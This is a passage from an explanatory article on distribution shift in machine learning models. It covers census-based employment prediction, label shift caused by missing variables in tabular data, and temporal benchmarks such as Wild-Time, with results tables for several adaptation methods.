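The researchers tested the method on census data, using random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person had a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and the method correctly attributed much of the drop to a change in how the inputs related to employment. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

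When a model lacks a relevant variable, a change in that variable's distribution can look like a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. Suppose that in two states, 40% of people without a degree and 80% of people with one have jobs. If 20% of a group have degrees in the first state and 60% in the second, the group's employment rate is 48% in the first and 64% in the second. A model that can't use education should predict "no job" for the group in the first state and "job" in the second, although the link between education and employment is the same in both.

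Other tests changed only the inputs. A model trained on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to people unlike those in the training data, and retraining with more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In another test, where young people were only overrepresented, more of the drop came from people who did appear in the training data but were hard to predict. Reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

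The features a neural network learns can make it look as if the labeling has changed. The researchers trained one network on satellite images in the ordinary way and another with a method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart. The second network lost less accuracy to changes in the features but more to changes in how features related to labels, and it was no more accurate on the new images than the first. This resembles the tumor classifier, where patches from one class moved into another class's cluster. The same features now went with different labels, even though nobody had redefined the labels.

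### Changed labeling in tables

Performance drops caused mainly by changed labeling seem to be common in tabular data. *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular data sets and found that changed labeling was the most common kind. Namkoong's talk on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, gives the share as 80% of 169 pairs of training and target data. All 169 pairs had a significant drop in performance, so the figure doesn't measure how common changed labeling is among shifts in general.

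Missing variables probably account for some of these cases. One model, trained on Californian records to predict income, did badly in Puerto Rico. The labeling differed most for occupations that require language skills, and the two places have different official languages. Adding information about language to the Californian training data improved the predictions for Puerto Rico.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs from three tabular data sets in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They also found that changed labeling is more common in tables and changed inputs are more common in images. They explain that a photograph usually contains all the information needed to label it, whereas a table often lacks important variables. The two studies share authors and use similar census data, so the second is only partly independent support. Its pairs also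 compare places rather than years, so neither count shows how often rules change over time.

### Testing models on later years

Wild-Time is a set of benchmarks in which models train on earlier data and predict later data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled six tasks and compared ordinary training with 12 other methods. Ordinary training gave these results:

| Task | Test data from the training period | Later test data |
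|---|---|---|
| Gender from a yearbook photograph | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (ranking score) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| News topic from a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject category from a paper's title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The figures are accuracies, except those for deaths, which give the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. None of the other 12 methods was consistently better on later data.

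The tasks mix several kinds of change. In the yearbooks, hairstyles and photographic styles changed over the decades. In paper titles, the phrase "neural network attack" was first popular in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. The most probable category for the same phrase may therefore have changed, which would be a concept shift.

Yao and colleagues also trained networks on both periods as a check, and concluded that distribution shift caused the drops. Iovine and colleagues argue that some later data are also harder. They divide an old model's accuracy in later years by the accuracy of models trained on those years. One yearbook model was 99% accurate on photographs from its own period, around 1970, and 77% accurate on later ones. That was still about 90% of the accuracy of newly trained models, which must therefore have been about 86% accurate on the later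 photographs. On these figures, about 13 points of the 22-point drop also affected new models, and about 9 came from the old model being out of date.

The 13 points may overstate how much harder the photographs became. The yearbook collection has only a few hundred pictures per year, so a model trained on one year may do worse because it has little data. The ratio also doesn't distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in how they are labeled, because a newly trained model can adapt to both.

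Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, saved a model after each period of training and tried to use the saved models to build one that would do better on future data. They averaged past weights, extended the latest change in the weights, or shrank the most recent weights toward zero. None of these methods consistently beat the most recent model. On a news task, even when they used future data to choose how far to extend the latest change, the best choice was sometimes to move the weights in the opposite direction.

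Shrinking the weights improved predictions on two news tasks, but not on Wild-Time. Madaan and colleagues found that the weights kept growing as training continued across time periods, and they attribute the benefit of shrinking them to reduced overconfidence. This fits the theory that links growing weights to confident errors.

A newer method makes a stronger assumption about how models change. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, keep most of a pretrained network fixed and adjust it through a small matrix that varies smoothly with time. Continuing the matrix's path gives a network for future years. These are the error rates on later data for the largest network they tested on each task:

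| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning in order of date | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | 12.5% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| News headlines | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Paper titles | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% |

The method halved the error on yearbooks but made little difference on the two text tasks. The text model was Llama 3, whose pretraining data probably included text from the test years, so the text results may understate the difficulty of predicting future text. The method can follow a trend when change is gradual, as with hairstyles, but an abrupt change in the rule, such as a new definition of "recent model", provides no trend to follow until the first new labels arrive.
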